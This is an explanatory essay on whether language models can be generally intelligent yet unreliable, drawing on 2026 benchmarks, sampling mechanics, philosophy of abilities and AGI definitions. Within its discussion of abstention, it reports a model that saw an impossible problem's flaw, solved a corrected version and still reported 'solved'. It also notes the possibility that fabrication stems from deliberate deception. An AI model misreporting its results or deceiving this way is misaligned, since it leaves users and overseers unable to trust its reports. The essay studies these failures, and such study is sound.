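# Can a system be generally intelligent and still unreliable?

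## What is the dispute about?

Large language models are the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best models of 2026 can solve physics problems that take a specialist about a day. They also get some very easy questions wrong, including some they have answered correctly before. Researchers and companies disagree about what this combination means, especially whether a system can be generally intelligent without being reliable. General intelligence is capability across many kinds of cognitive task, including new ones, though definitions differ on how evenly that capability must be spread across tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are. It differs from accuracy, which is the average share of tasks a system gets right.

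The hard task comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 test that gave five AI systems 50 unpublished physics problems collected from specialists. One problem is to calculate the "Page time" of a black string, a quantity from the theory of how black holes release information. A published paper had worked out a similar case in five dimensions, and one of its authors needed about a day to redo the calculation in four. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved this problem and 48 of the other 49 without human hints, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. None of the five systems solved the remaining problem. In several other cases, the researchers first marked Astra wrong and then found that the mistake was in the expert's solution.

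The failure on an easy question comes from *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a study in which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. One question was when England last won a major football trophy. The answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings. Most answers in the study were accurate, and Full Fact counted only a handful of clear consistency failures.

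The comparison may be unfair. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes an argument by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, that people who judge AI by its silly mistakes are often using old, free versions, while people impressed by it are using the newest paid ones, so the two groups talk past each other. Astra also came out on 3 September, when most of Full Fact's ten weeks had passed. But a later test answers much of this objection. In November Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of easy questions (school arithmetic, simple logic, basic reading) that each model must answer many times. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top scorer, GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that did so well in physics, was right every time on just over 92% of the question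 families. When one correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. These figures come from a news article and vary with how much computing each model uses per answer, but they concern current models at the top of the range.

Karpathy calls the general pattern "jagged intelligence", a term he coined in 2024 (The Indian Express, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*). The term covers unevenness between tasks, such as when a system solves olympiad mathematics problems but fails an everyday question. Full Fact and DeepMind measured a narrower kind of unevenness, between attempts at the same task. Both kinds come up in the dispute.

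The complaint is older than language models. In the 1980s, critics called expert systems "brittle" because these programs, which applied a specialist's hand-written rules, did well inside their field but failed abruptly just outside it.

### Why the same question can get different answers

A developer first trains a model to predict text. The model reads a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable, repeating this over an enormous amount of text. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, gives a small example of this method. He wrote out solutions to the 15 puzzle, the game of sliding numbered tiles into order, as sentences in a language of 17 symbols.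 The first 16 symbols describe the starting board, each later one names the tile that slides, and a full stop marks the end. A model that predicts the next symbol after the starting board is therefore predicting the next move.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model further to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer. Karpathy says this is why models have improved so much more at mathematics and coding than at writing or consulting, which have no clear score to train against.

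The variation enters when the model writes its reply. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

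$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

In February 2026, a question spread online: I want to wash my car, and the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? Suppose that at the point where a model's reply settles on an answer, "drive" has probability 0.7 and "walk" 0.3. At temperature 1, the software picks "drive" 70% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so it picks "drive" about 84% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. The model builds the rest of its reply on the word already picked, so two replies to the same question can reach opposite answers because of a single pick.

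In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times through Opper, a company that sells access to many models. GPT-5 chose "drive" in seven runs, while GPT-5.2, a later model, was consistently wrong and never chose it. Lowering the temperature would not fix this, because it removes variation but leaves the model's most likely answer in place, right or wrong. The question is also less trivial than it looks, since only 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same two options chose "drive". Chandra and colleagues ran the full physics set only once for each system and warned that another run could give different answers, so Astra's 49 out of 50 measures its accuracy but not its consistency.

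### The failures and their names

A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a man who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time his mile run, stopped the timer after a few seconds, and was told he had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Fabrications can be harder to spot in technical work. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of code-writing models, documents replies that make a fabrication look credible by adding a version number or a quotation from a vendor's manual.

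*Inconsistency* means giving different answers to the same question, or to questions that should have the same answer. In Wunderlich's test, a model called Sonar wrote much the same essay every time, about the energy used to produce the food a walker burns. But it concluded "drive" in the first run and "walk" in the next ten.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers, each with 80% confidence, about 80 of them will be right. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, complained that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether their answers were correct or out of date.

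*Abstention* is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested it with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a copy with one value or assumption changed to make it physically impossible. Models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". In one impossible problem, a gauge shows the left end of a beam moving down, but the other data imply that it rises by about 3.5 millimetres. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then discarded the gauge reading, solved the corrected problem and reported the original as "solved".

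An *agent* is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. Astra worked as an agent in the physics test, where it could search the literature, write and run scripts, and spend up to eight hours on most problems.

### Three positions

The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might one day look back on it as the model with which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports both his remark and a reply from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of learning in unfamiliar puzzles. The foundation said that Astra's near-perfect score on the test, under one of two set-ups, was not proof of AGI. The dispute involves three positions on unreliability.

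Some people see unreliability as a shortfall in intelligence, because they think a system that really understood something would not get it wrong on the next attempt. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) granted that Astra was impressive and called the robustness of its new abilities "THE key question".

Others treat unreliability as a separate engineering problem, which developers can solve with better tools, checks and training without changing the system's intelligence. When the invented running time came up on a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "known issue", said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer, and guessed that a fix might take another year.

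Another view is that capability and reliability lie on a single scale. On this view, a task that a model gets right seven times in ten is just near the limit of its ability, and such failures become rarer as capability rises, without any separate effort to improve reliability.

In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, held parts of several positions at once. Its report on the limitations of AI systems, *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues), named "insufficient reliability" among the obstacles to AGI, by which the institute means AI that could automate most cognitive labour. AISI's summary of the report, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, explains that errors make people unwilling to use a system where the stakes are high, small slips accumulate over a long task, and confident mistakes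 suggest that a system has little awareness of what it knows. But it adds that hallucinations "may not always reveal capability limitations", since they might come from training that encourages confident claims, or even from deliberate deception.

A system can be both generally intelligent and unreliable. Similarly, an accountant may know the rules well but make up figures when she is in a hurry. She cannot be trusted to do the accounts unsupervised, and teaching her more accountancy would not make her more reliable.

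There are two reasons for caution about the report. AISI mostly interviewed experts who expect that enlarging today's kind of model will be enough for AGI, and parts of the report's list of shortcomings are now dated, though the complaint about reliability has held up better. Most of the interviewees counted a lack of original insight among the major shortcomings. But in August 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* about ten major problems that OpenAI said it had solved, including one he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime.

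### Four senses of "separable"

"Separable" has at least four meanings, and AISI's two statements look odd only if these are treated as one. The question can be conceptual (could one exist without the other?), statistical (do they vary independently across systems?), causal (do they depend on different mechanisms?) or practical (can developers improve one without the other?). Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a car's engine power and braking depend on different parts, and a mechanic can improve the brakes without touching the engine. But the two may still be correlated across the cars on sale, because people who buy fast cars want good brakes.

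The conceptual dispute is over whether a system could be generally intelligent but unreliable, or whether that description contradicts itself. The answer depends on what the words mean, so no benchmark can settle it alone. The reverse case is clearly possible, since a pocket calculator is highly reliable and has no general intelligence.

Answering the statistical question requires evidence from many systems. Yang and Wang compared 14 models on how many valid problems they solved and how many impossible ones they rejected. The two rankings broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean identical order), but there were exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of 30 impossible ones, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. An earlier mathematics benchmark, SOOHAK, tested models of the GPT-5 generation. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark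 reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, larger models and longer reasoning raised the share of problems solved but brought no matching gain in recognising the 99 flawed ones, and no model recognised half of them. Three of the newer models in Yang and Wang's test, including Astra, rejected all 30 impossible problems, but the two tests differ too much to show that the weakness has gone.

Yang and Wang's most telling result on causes comes from three recent models, which together missed 12 flawed problems. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected problem but still reported "solved", so the fault lay in the reporting. For the car-wash question, Wunderlich suggests a different explanation. He thinks models that sometimes answer correctly have the capability, but that it competes with a rule of thumb that short distances should be walked. He inferred this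 from the models' replies, without examining their internal workings. If he is right, a single process of weighing cues produces both the correct answers and the wrong ones, which makes it hard to separate the intelligence from the unreliability.

Answering the practical question requires an intervention, and Yang and Wang tried a small one. They retested four models from one company, replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the defect and the reason. Three of the four models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. Changing the wording is about the crudest intervention available, so retraining a model or having something else check its work would not necessarily cause the same drop in valid problems solved.

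## Can you have an ability that you exercise unreliably?

Whether a system could be generally intelligent and still unreliable depends partly on what it takes to have an ability. Cognitive scientists often treat an ability as something inside a system that its behaviour may fail to show, so a system can have an ability and still fail frequently. Some philosophers think having an ability means succeeding often enough, so a system that keeps failing at a task cannot do it.

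### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" and get lost in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. They know how to conjugate "swim" and how clauses fit together, but they make these mistakes because of limits on their attention or working memory. By contrast, someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

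Firestone, a psychologist, thinks researchers should compare people and machines the way developmental psychologists compare adults and infants, by first removing obstacles unrelated to the knowledge being tested. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall or just that they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at an object that floated than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall.

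Some machine failures look different when people are tested under the same constraints. Image-recognition programs confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, their choices agreed with the programs' more often than chance would predict. This is evidence against the critics who took the programs' mistakes as a sign that they saw nothing like what people see.

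Chomsky's definition of competence relies on knowledge, and people disagree about whether a language model knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid this problem by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely its behaviour meets that standard in a given test. A competent system can therefore still fail often, but the definition does not specify how often it must succeed under those ideal conditions.

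### How often must an ability succeed?

Jaster (2020) defends a "success view" in *Agents' Abilities*, on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Jaster distinguishes this proportion from a person's track record, which covers only attempts she has actually made. A beginner who hits the bull's-eye with her only dart has a perfect track record, but she lacks the ability because she would miss in most of the other situations in which she might have thrown.

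Ernest Sosa gives reliability a similar role in virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of the knower's abilities. For Sosa, a competence is a disposition to succeed often enough when one tries in suitable conditions. Jaster notes that Sosa also stresses that people can get better at something by learning to recognise when not to try. A model that learns to abstain on the right questions has improved in this way, even if it solves no more problems than before.

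These accounts seem to favour the view that unreliability is a shortfall in intelligence. A system that rarely succeeds at a task under any conditions lacks the ability, rather than having it and exercising it unreliably. But Jaster's account is more forgiving than it looks, partly because the proportion of successes it requires varies with the context. Someone who has driven once or twice can truthfully say "I can drive" when a car has to be moved across an empty car park, but not when it has to cross a crowded city. The quality of the result matters too. We usually call the pianist who gives the finer performance the better player, even if her rival can give a lesser one in far more circumstances.

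Jaster's account also allows for *masks*, which stop a disposition from showing without removing it. A disposition is a tendency that a thing has even when it isn't showing it, such as dry sugar's tendency to dissolve in water. If a gust of wind blows a good golfer's ball off course, she misses the putt but still has the ability to putt. The account correctly implies this, because the relevant situations include many with different winds, and she succeeds in enough of them. She does lack the more specific ability to hole this putt in this wind.

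It follows that someone can have an ability and exercise it unreliably, even for years, if she works in bad enough conditions. A good golfer might miss most of her putts on a stormy coast, but if she missed as often in every kind of weather, she would not have the ability to putt well. Having an ability therefore requires some reliability in suitable conditions, but not a good record in the conditions where the system actually works. This partly answers the conceptual question. The next question is which conditions count as suitable for a language model.

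Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, say a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for drawing tokens. A model "tries" to do a task when its trying to do so is the best explanation of its output, and they take no view on whether models have intentions.

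Under one proposed test, a model counts as trying to do a task if its output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it still gives 57 if the user changes 23 to 24, so it wasn't adding. BERT, an early language model, had a subtler version of this problem. It scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its score dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed.

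An evaluator who follows this method throws out the answers that were not attempts and asks how reliably the rest succeed. This could overrate a model that seldom tries. Jaster discusses a related problem for the simple theory that you can do whatever you would do if you intended to. A patient in a coma would raise her arm if she intended to, but she cannot form the intention, so she cannot raise her arm. Harding and Sharadin guard against overrating models that seldom try by treating a result as weaker evidence the more answers the evaluator has thrown out.

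Their account also allows for masks. If a company filters out all of a model's harmful text before it reaches users, the model can still produce such text, although the combined system cannot.

### A solver that is right one time in three

Suppose that a model attempts the same mathematics problem many times, with the same wording, and gets it right in a third of its attempts. The answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Everyday speech gives some support both to saying that the model can solve the problem and to saying that it can't. Boylan points out in *Abilities and Success* that once someone has sunk a putt, we have to concede that she was able to. But if she says beforehand that she can, she is claiming that sinking it is within her control, and a fluke would not show that.

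A random number picker also gets the answer right sometimes. Harding and Sharadin imagine an extreme case, a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and draws every token at random. Any reply that a language model has ever written is one that UNIFORM might produce. If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, known as pass@k, is

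$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1/3$, the solver needs 12 attempts to have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The number picker, with $p = 1/1000$, needs about 4,600. Both chances approach certainty with more attempts, so eventual success does not show that a system has any ability.

The rate of success is much more informative. The number picker would get at least two out of three right only about three times in a million. But what counts as a high rate depends on how many answers are possible. Someone who tries to draw a red card from a shuffled pack succeeds half the time, and Jaster rightly calls this mere luck. GPT-5 answered the car-wash question correctly in seven of ten runs, but this is weak evidence that it had worked out the answer, because flipping a coin would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

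A program can also beat chance without having the ability. If a third of the problems in a test have the answer 12, a program that always prints 12 will score a third. The test for trying helps here, but because our solver's answer can change even when its input doesn't, we have to compare success rates instead of single answers. If the numbers in a problem change, the solver should find the new answer about a third of the time. If only the wording changes, its success rate should stay roughly the same. A solver that drops to zero on fresh versions had probably memorised the original answer.

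Even if the solver passes all these tests, which would show that its successes are more than luck, one in three may be too few for an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, sorts problems by the model's chance of solving them. Below a tiny bound $\epsilon$, success is practically impossible. Above a higher bound $\delta$, the model has a stable capability, and the problems in between are at the frontier of its learning. The definition allows $\delta$ to be 0.3, which would make our solver capable, or 0.5, which would not. The right threshold depends on why we are asking. Harding and Sharadin point out that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

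The pattern of a solver's wrong answers also matters. Suppose its errors scatter, so that no single wrong number appears in more than 5% of attempts. If we run it a hundred times and take the most common answer, we will almost always get the right one. But if a solver gives the same wrong number every time it fails, the most common answer will almost always be wrong.

The two solvers have the same success rate, but only the one with scattered errors has an ability that the random draw was masking. Randomness explains the other solver's successes, not its failures, so removing it would lower the success rate. A sceptic could reply that taking a vote creates a new system. Harding and Sharadin count the method of drawing tokens as a background condition, but they also say that elaborate machinery around a model can amount to a new model. Voting falls somewhere between the two.

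### When is a failure only a performance error?

The obvious objection is that this reasoning can excuse any failure. Whenever a model fails, its defenders can blame the wording, random sampling or a lack of time to think. If no failure could count as evidence against a competence, we learn nothing from being told that a model has it.

Firestone describes two cases in which this excuse failed. Chimpanzees who grow up around people don't learn to speak, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it much less likely that the vocal tract is the explanation. In the other case, Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. The networks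 did little better than guess. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Poor eyesight didn't explain the failure, and neither could a restricted list of labels, since people also had only "same" and "different" to choose from. These were older vision networks, so we can't conclude much about the models of 2026 from this result.

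For the excuse to be legitimate, someone should be able to identify what interfered and show that the system succeeds without it. Millière and Rathkopf describe several experiments that come close to meeting this standard. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

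Too little computation can also keep a system from using an ability it has. Huginn, an experimental model, can run its internal calculation for more or fewer steps before it answers. In one test sentence, someone tries to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but has to get larger jars because the blank "were too big". After a few steps, Huginn favoured "jars" for the blank. After more steps, it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. The model and the question were the same throughout, so the early mistake did not show that Huginn was unable to solve the problem.

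The interference can also come from inside the model. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method for adding, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with its results on new sums until further training removed them. An observer who saw only its answers could easily have concluded that the network had not yet learned to add.

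Restoring a system's success does not always show that it had the ability all along, because the remedy might have added the ability. Many image networks classify a cat-shaped picture with elephant-skin texture as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues retrained such networks on images whose texture did not help identify the object, and the networks began to classify by shape. Firestone takes this to show that they could have used shape all along. But retraining changes a network, so the result may show only that the networks could learn to use shape. Modular addition is a stronger case, because researchers found the general method inside the network before the further training had removed the memorised answers. Huginn is an even clearer case, because nobody retrained it.

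The obstacle must also be separate from the ability under test, and people can disagree about whether it is. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the solver must say what MNO becomes. Language models did well on these puzzles, but Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the worse results. Giving a model a tool for counting would test their explanation. But even if the tool helped, someone who thinks that keeping track of positions is part of the reasoning would still call the original errors a failure of reasoning.

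We excuse errors in people more readily than in models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against demanding near-perfect accuracy from a neural network while ignoring the slips people make on the same task. The remedy is to ask for the same evidence in both cases. When an expert slips, we can often point to tiredness or haste, and she usually gets it right after a rest.

Wunderlich suggests that a rule of thumb about short distances may interfere with the right answer to the car-wash question. That would be a good excuse for wrong answers if researchers found the rule at work inside a model, suppressed it, and saw the model choose "drive" consistently, including on new questions of the same kind.

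## Do definitions of general intelligence require reliability?

Reliability has a different role in different definitions of general intelligence. Having an ability requires some reliability in suitable conditions, but general intelligence covers many abilities, so a definition of it also needs a way to combine them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter average a system's results over many tasks, so success at one can make up for failure at another. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead set a minimum for each task. François Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns, and that the system's results are only a product of its intelligence.

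### Legg and Hutter's average

"Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", according to Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Their "agent" is anything that acts and receives rewards, so a person or a dog counts as well as a program. They turn the definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

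Here $\pi$ is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is a situation, such as a game or puzzle, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward, which is the agent's average total over many fresh runs of the same environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The sum of the weighted rewards over all environments in $E$ is $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence.

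Suppose one agent earns 0.8 every time it enters an environment, while another earns 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise earns nothing. The second agent's expected reward is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, the same as the first agent's. The variance of the reward is zero for the first agent and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for the second, but variance doesn't appear in the formula. If the two agents differed in this way in every environment, they would be equally intelligent under the formula. The second agent would score higher if it failed less often, but being unpredictable doesn't in itself lower its score.

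Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligent agent need not succeed in every situation, as long as it takes the actions most likely to succeed. In their example, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a player "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note whenever she says yes, so a sensible player soon says yes every time, not knowing that a yes in the thirteenth round will get her shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. This standard allows for bad luck, but not for a language model that gives a wrong answer because the software happened to draw an unlikely token, since that model has failed to take the best action available.

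Even so, an agent that makes random errors can rank quite high, above some reliable specialists. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a simple learning program that takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random the other 10%. They rank it above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue played superbly but could do nothing else.

Consistency matters more in some environments than in others. $E$ includes environments that give a reward only if the agent gets ten steps right in a row. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.8 will earn the reward only about 11% of the time, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. Inconsistency lowers the expected reward this much only because the reward depends on an unbroken run.

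How much such environments count depends on the weights, which are in dispute. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this reason for the weights. Simplicity here depends on the length of the program needed to describe an environment, not on how easy people find it. Most people find the car-wash question easy, but a program describing a world with cars, roads and car washes would be very long, so a wrong answer would barely affect the score.

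Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. An unreliable system may have less universal intelligence than a reliable one, but the formula includes no minimum score or level of reliability for general intelligence.

### Chollet's efficient learner

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure takes into account what the system started with, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. He calls skill "merely the output" of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data could make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it could barely generalise.

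Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar game. One wins 80% of its games after 20 games of practice, and the other wins 99.9% after 20 million. The second is more reliable, but the first may well be more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Reliability on a heavily practised task is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, and occasional mistakes are only weak evidence that a fast learner lacks it.

Reliability matters more when we measure how quickly a program learned, because we have to decide what success rate counts as having learned. If winning 75% of games is enough, the first program learned the game within 20 games, but it hasn't learned it yet if the standard is 99%.

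The ARC puzzles are Chollet's attempt to put his definition into practice, and Astra's score on them prompted the argument about AGI in September. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is largely sympathetic to Chollet but questions the definition itself. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word.

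### A minimum for each task

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework called "Levels of AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes its two dimensions. Performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. A "Competent" AGI must match the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The next levels are "Expert" (90th percentile), "Virtuoso" (99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). In this framework, the systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

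Because the standard comes from people, it is strictest where people rarely make mistakes. Suppose the median skilled adult adds up a short bill correctly 99 times out of 100. A model that does so 92 times is below Competent at this task, however well it does at physics. But a Competent AGI needs to reach the standard only on "most" tasks, so it could do very badly on some. The comparison also depends on what evaluators measure. If they compare average scores, a model that gets the same 80 questions right every day will rank equal to one that gets a different 80 right each day.

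Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the framework treats every system as either narrow or general, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, and they proposed five degrees of generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the framework with a fuller list of human cognitive abilities, and says that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people. Without those comparisons, nobody can work out a system's percentile.

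*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter about weak spots. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and gives a system its worst result in each family. A system that scores 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 on three reasoning tests gets 0.3 for reasoning, although its average is about 0.72. The paper also explicitly requires robustness, so a system can reach a given level only if its score doesn't drop too far when evaluators alter the tests. But the score on each test could still be an average over good and bad attempts, so the worst test result may not reflect the system's worst attempt.

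Another approach is to separate generality from capability. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, a 2021 study, compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that involved continuing or completing a series of letters. Using a measure of each puzzle's difficulty, it rated people and programs as more general if their successes were concentrated on the easier puzzles. Most people showed more generality than the programs, many of which were written specially for such puzzles. Programs that gave the same letter every time mostly had low generality, because their few successes had little to do with difficulty. The exception always answered "a", which happened to be right on a few easy puzzles. By this standard, a system that solves research problems but misses easy questions is less general than one that fails only on hard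 problems. The measure therefore covers part of reliability, since it is easier to predict where the second system will fail.

Marcus's 2022 definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describes a flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person. Under this definition, a system that is much less reliable than people cannot be generally intelligent.

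### Four points out of a hundred

Marcus also contributed to a definition in which reliability has a smaller and more ambiguous role. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (October 2025) defined AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill in using them. To measure this, they adapted a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They chose ten abilities and gave each ten points, so a total of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

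| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Fabrication is scored under memory retrieval. Six of the ten points there are for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and four are for not making things up. One sample question asks which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought there. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got four points for fluency and none for avoiding fabrication. The scoring is too coarse to show whether GPT-5 fabricated less.

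Hendrycks and colleagues would give a score of 96% to a system that fabricated often but was perfect at everything else. They would not call it AGI, because they reserve that name for a score of 100%, and they list fabrication among the problems that developers must solve to get there. They also warn that a total can hide a crippling weakness, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to store any long-term memories. They compare a mind to an engine that is limited by its weakest parts, and recommend publishing the separate scores alongside the total. The comparison is a good argument against adding up the scores at all, because a car without a fuel pump won't run, however good its engine block is.

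Hendrycks and colleagues do not include consistency among their ten abilities. They suggest rephrasing questions, but mainly to catch models whose developers trained them on the test. A model that answers the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next might or might not get the points, depending on when someone tests it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also criticize a common remedy for fabrication, letting a model look things up. They call this a "capability contortion" because the search tool compensates for poor recall without improving it. If they are right, developers can make a product more reliable without making the model more intelligent. People who see reliability as a separate engineering problem would expect this, but Hendrycks and colleagues would not agree that the problem was separate, because they count the poor recall itself as a gap in intelligence.

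### The exchange in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that current language models already have general intelligence. It starts from a common definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The word "can" leaves open how often the system must succeed.

Chen and colleagues first remove conditions that people themselves don't meet. Johnson, who wrote about their article for the university, explains that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a brain or surpass humans, but it does need abilities in many fields and strong performance within them. Chen and colleagues then gather evidence in tiers. The lowest tier includes ordinary conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in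 several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They think the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third.

They respond to the objection that AI systems fabricate by saying that hallucination is becoming less common but "does not in any case disqualify general intelligence", since people also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi quoted this reply in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They also accuse industry leaders of setting commercial standards, such as perfect reliability, that no individual person could meet.

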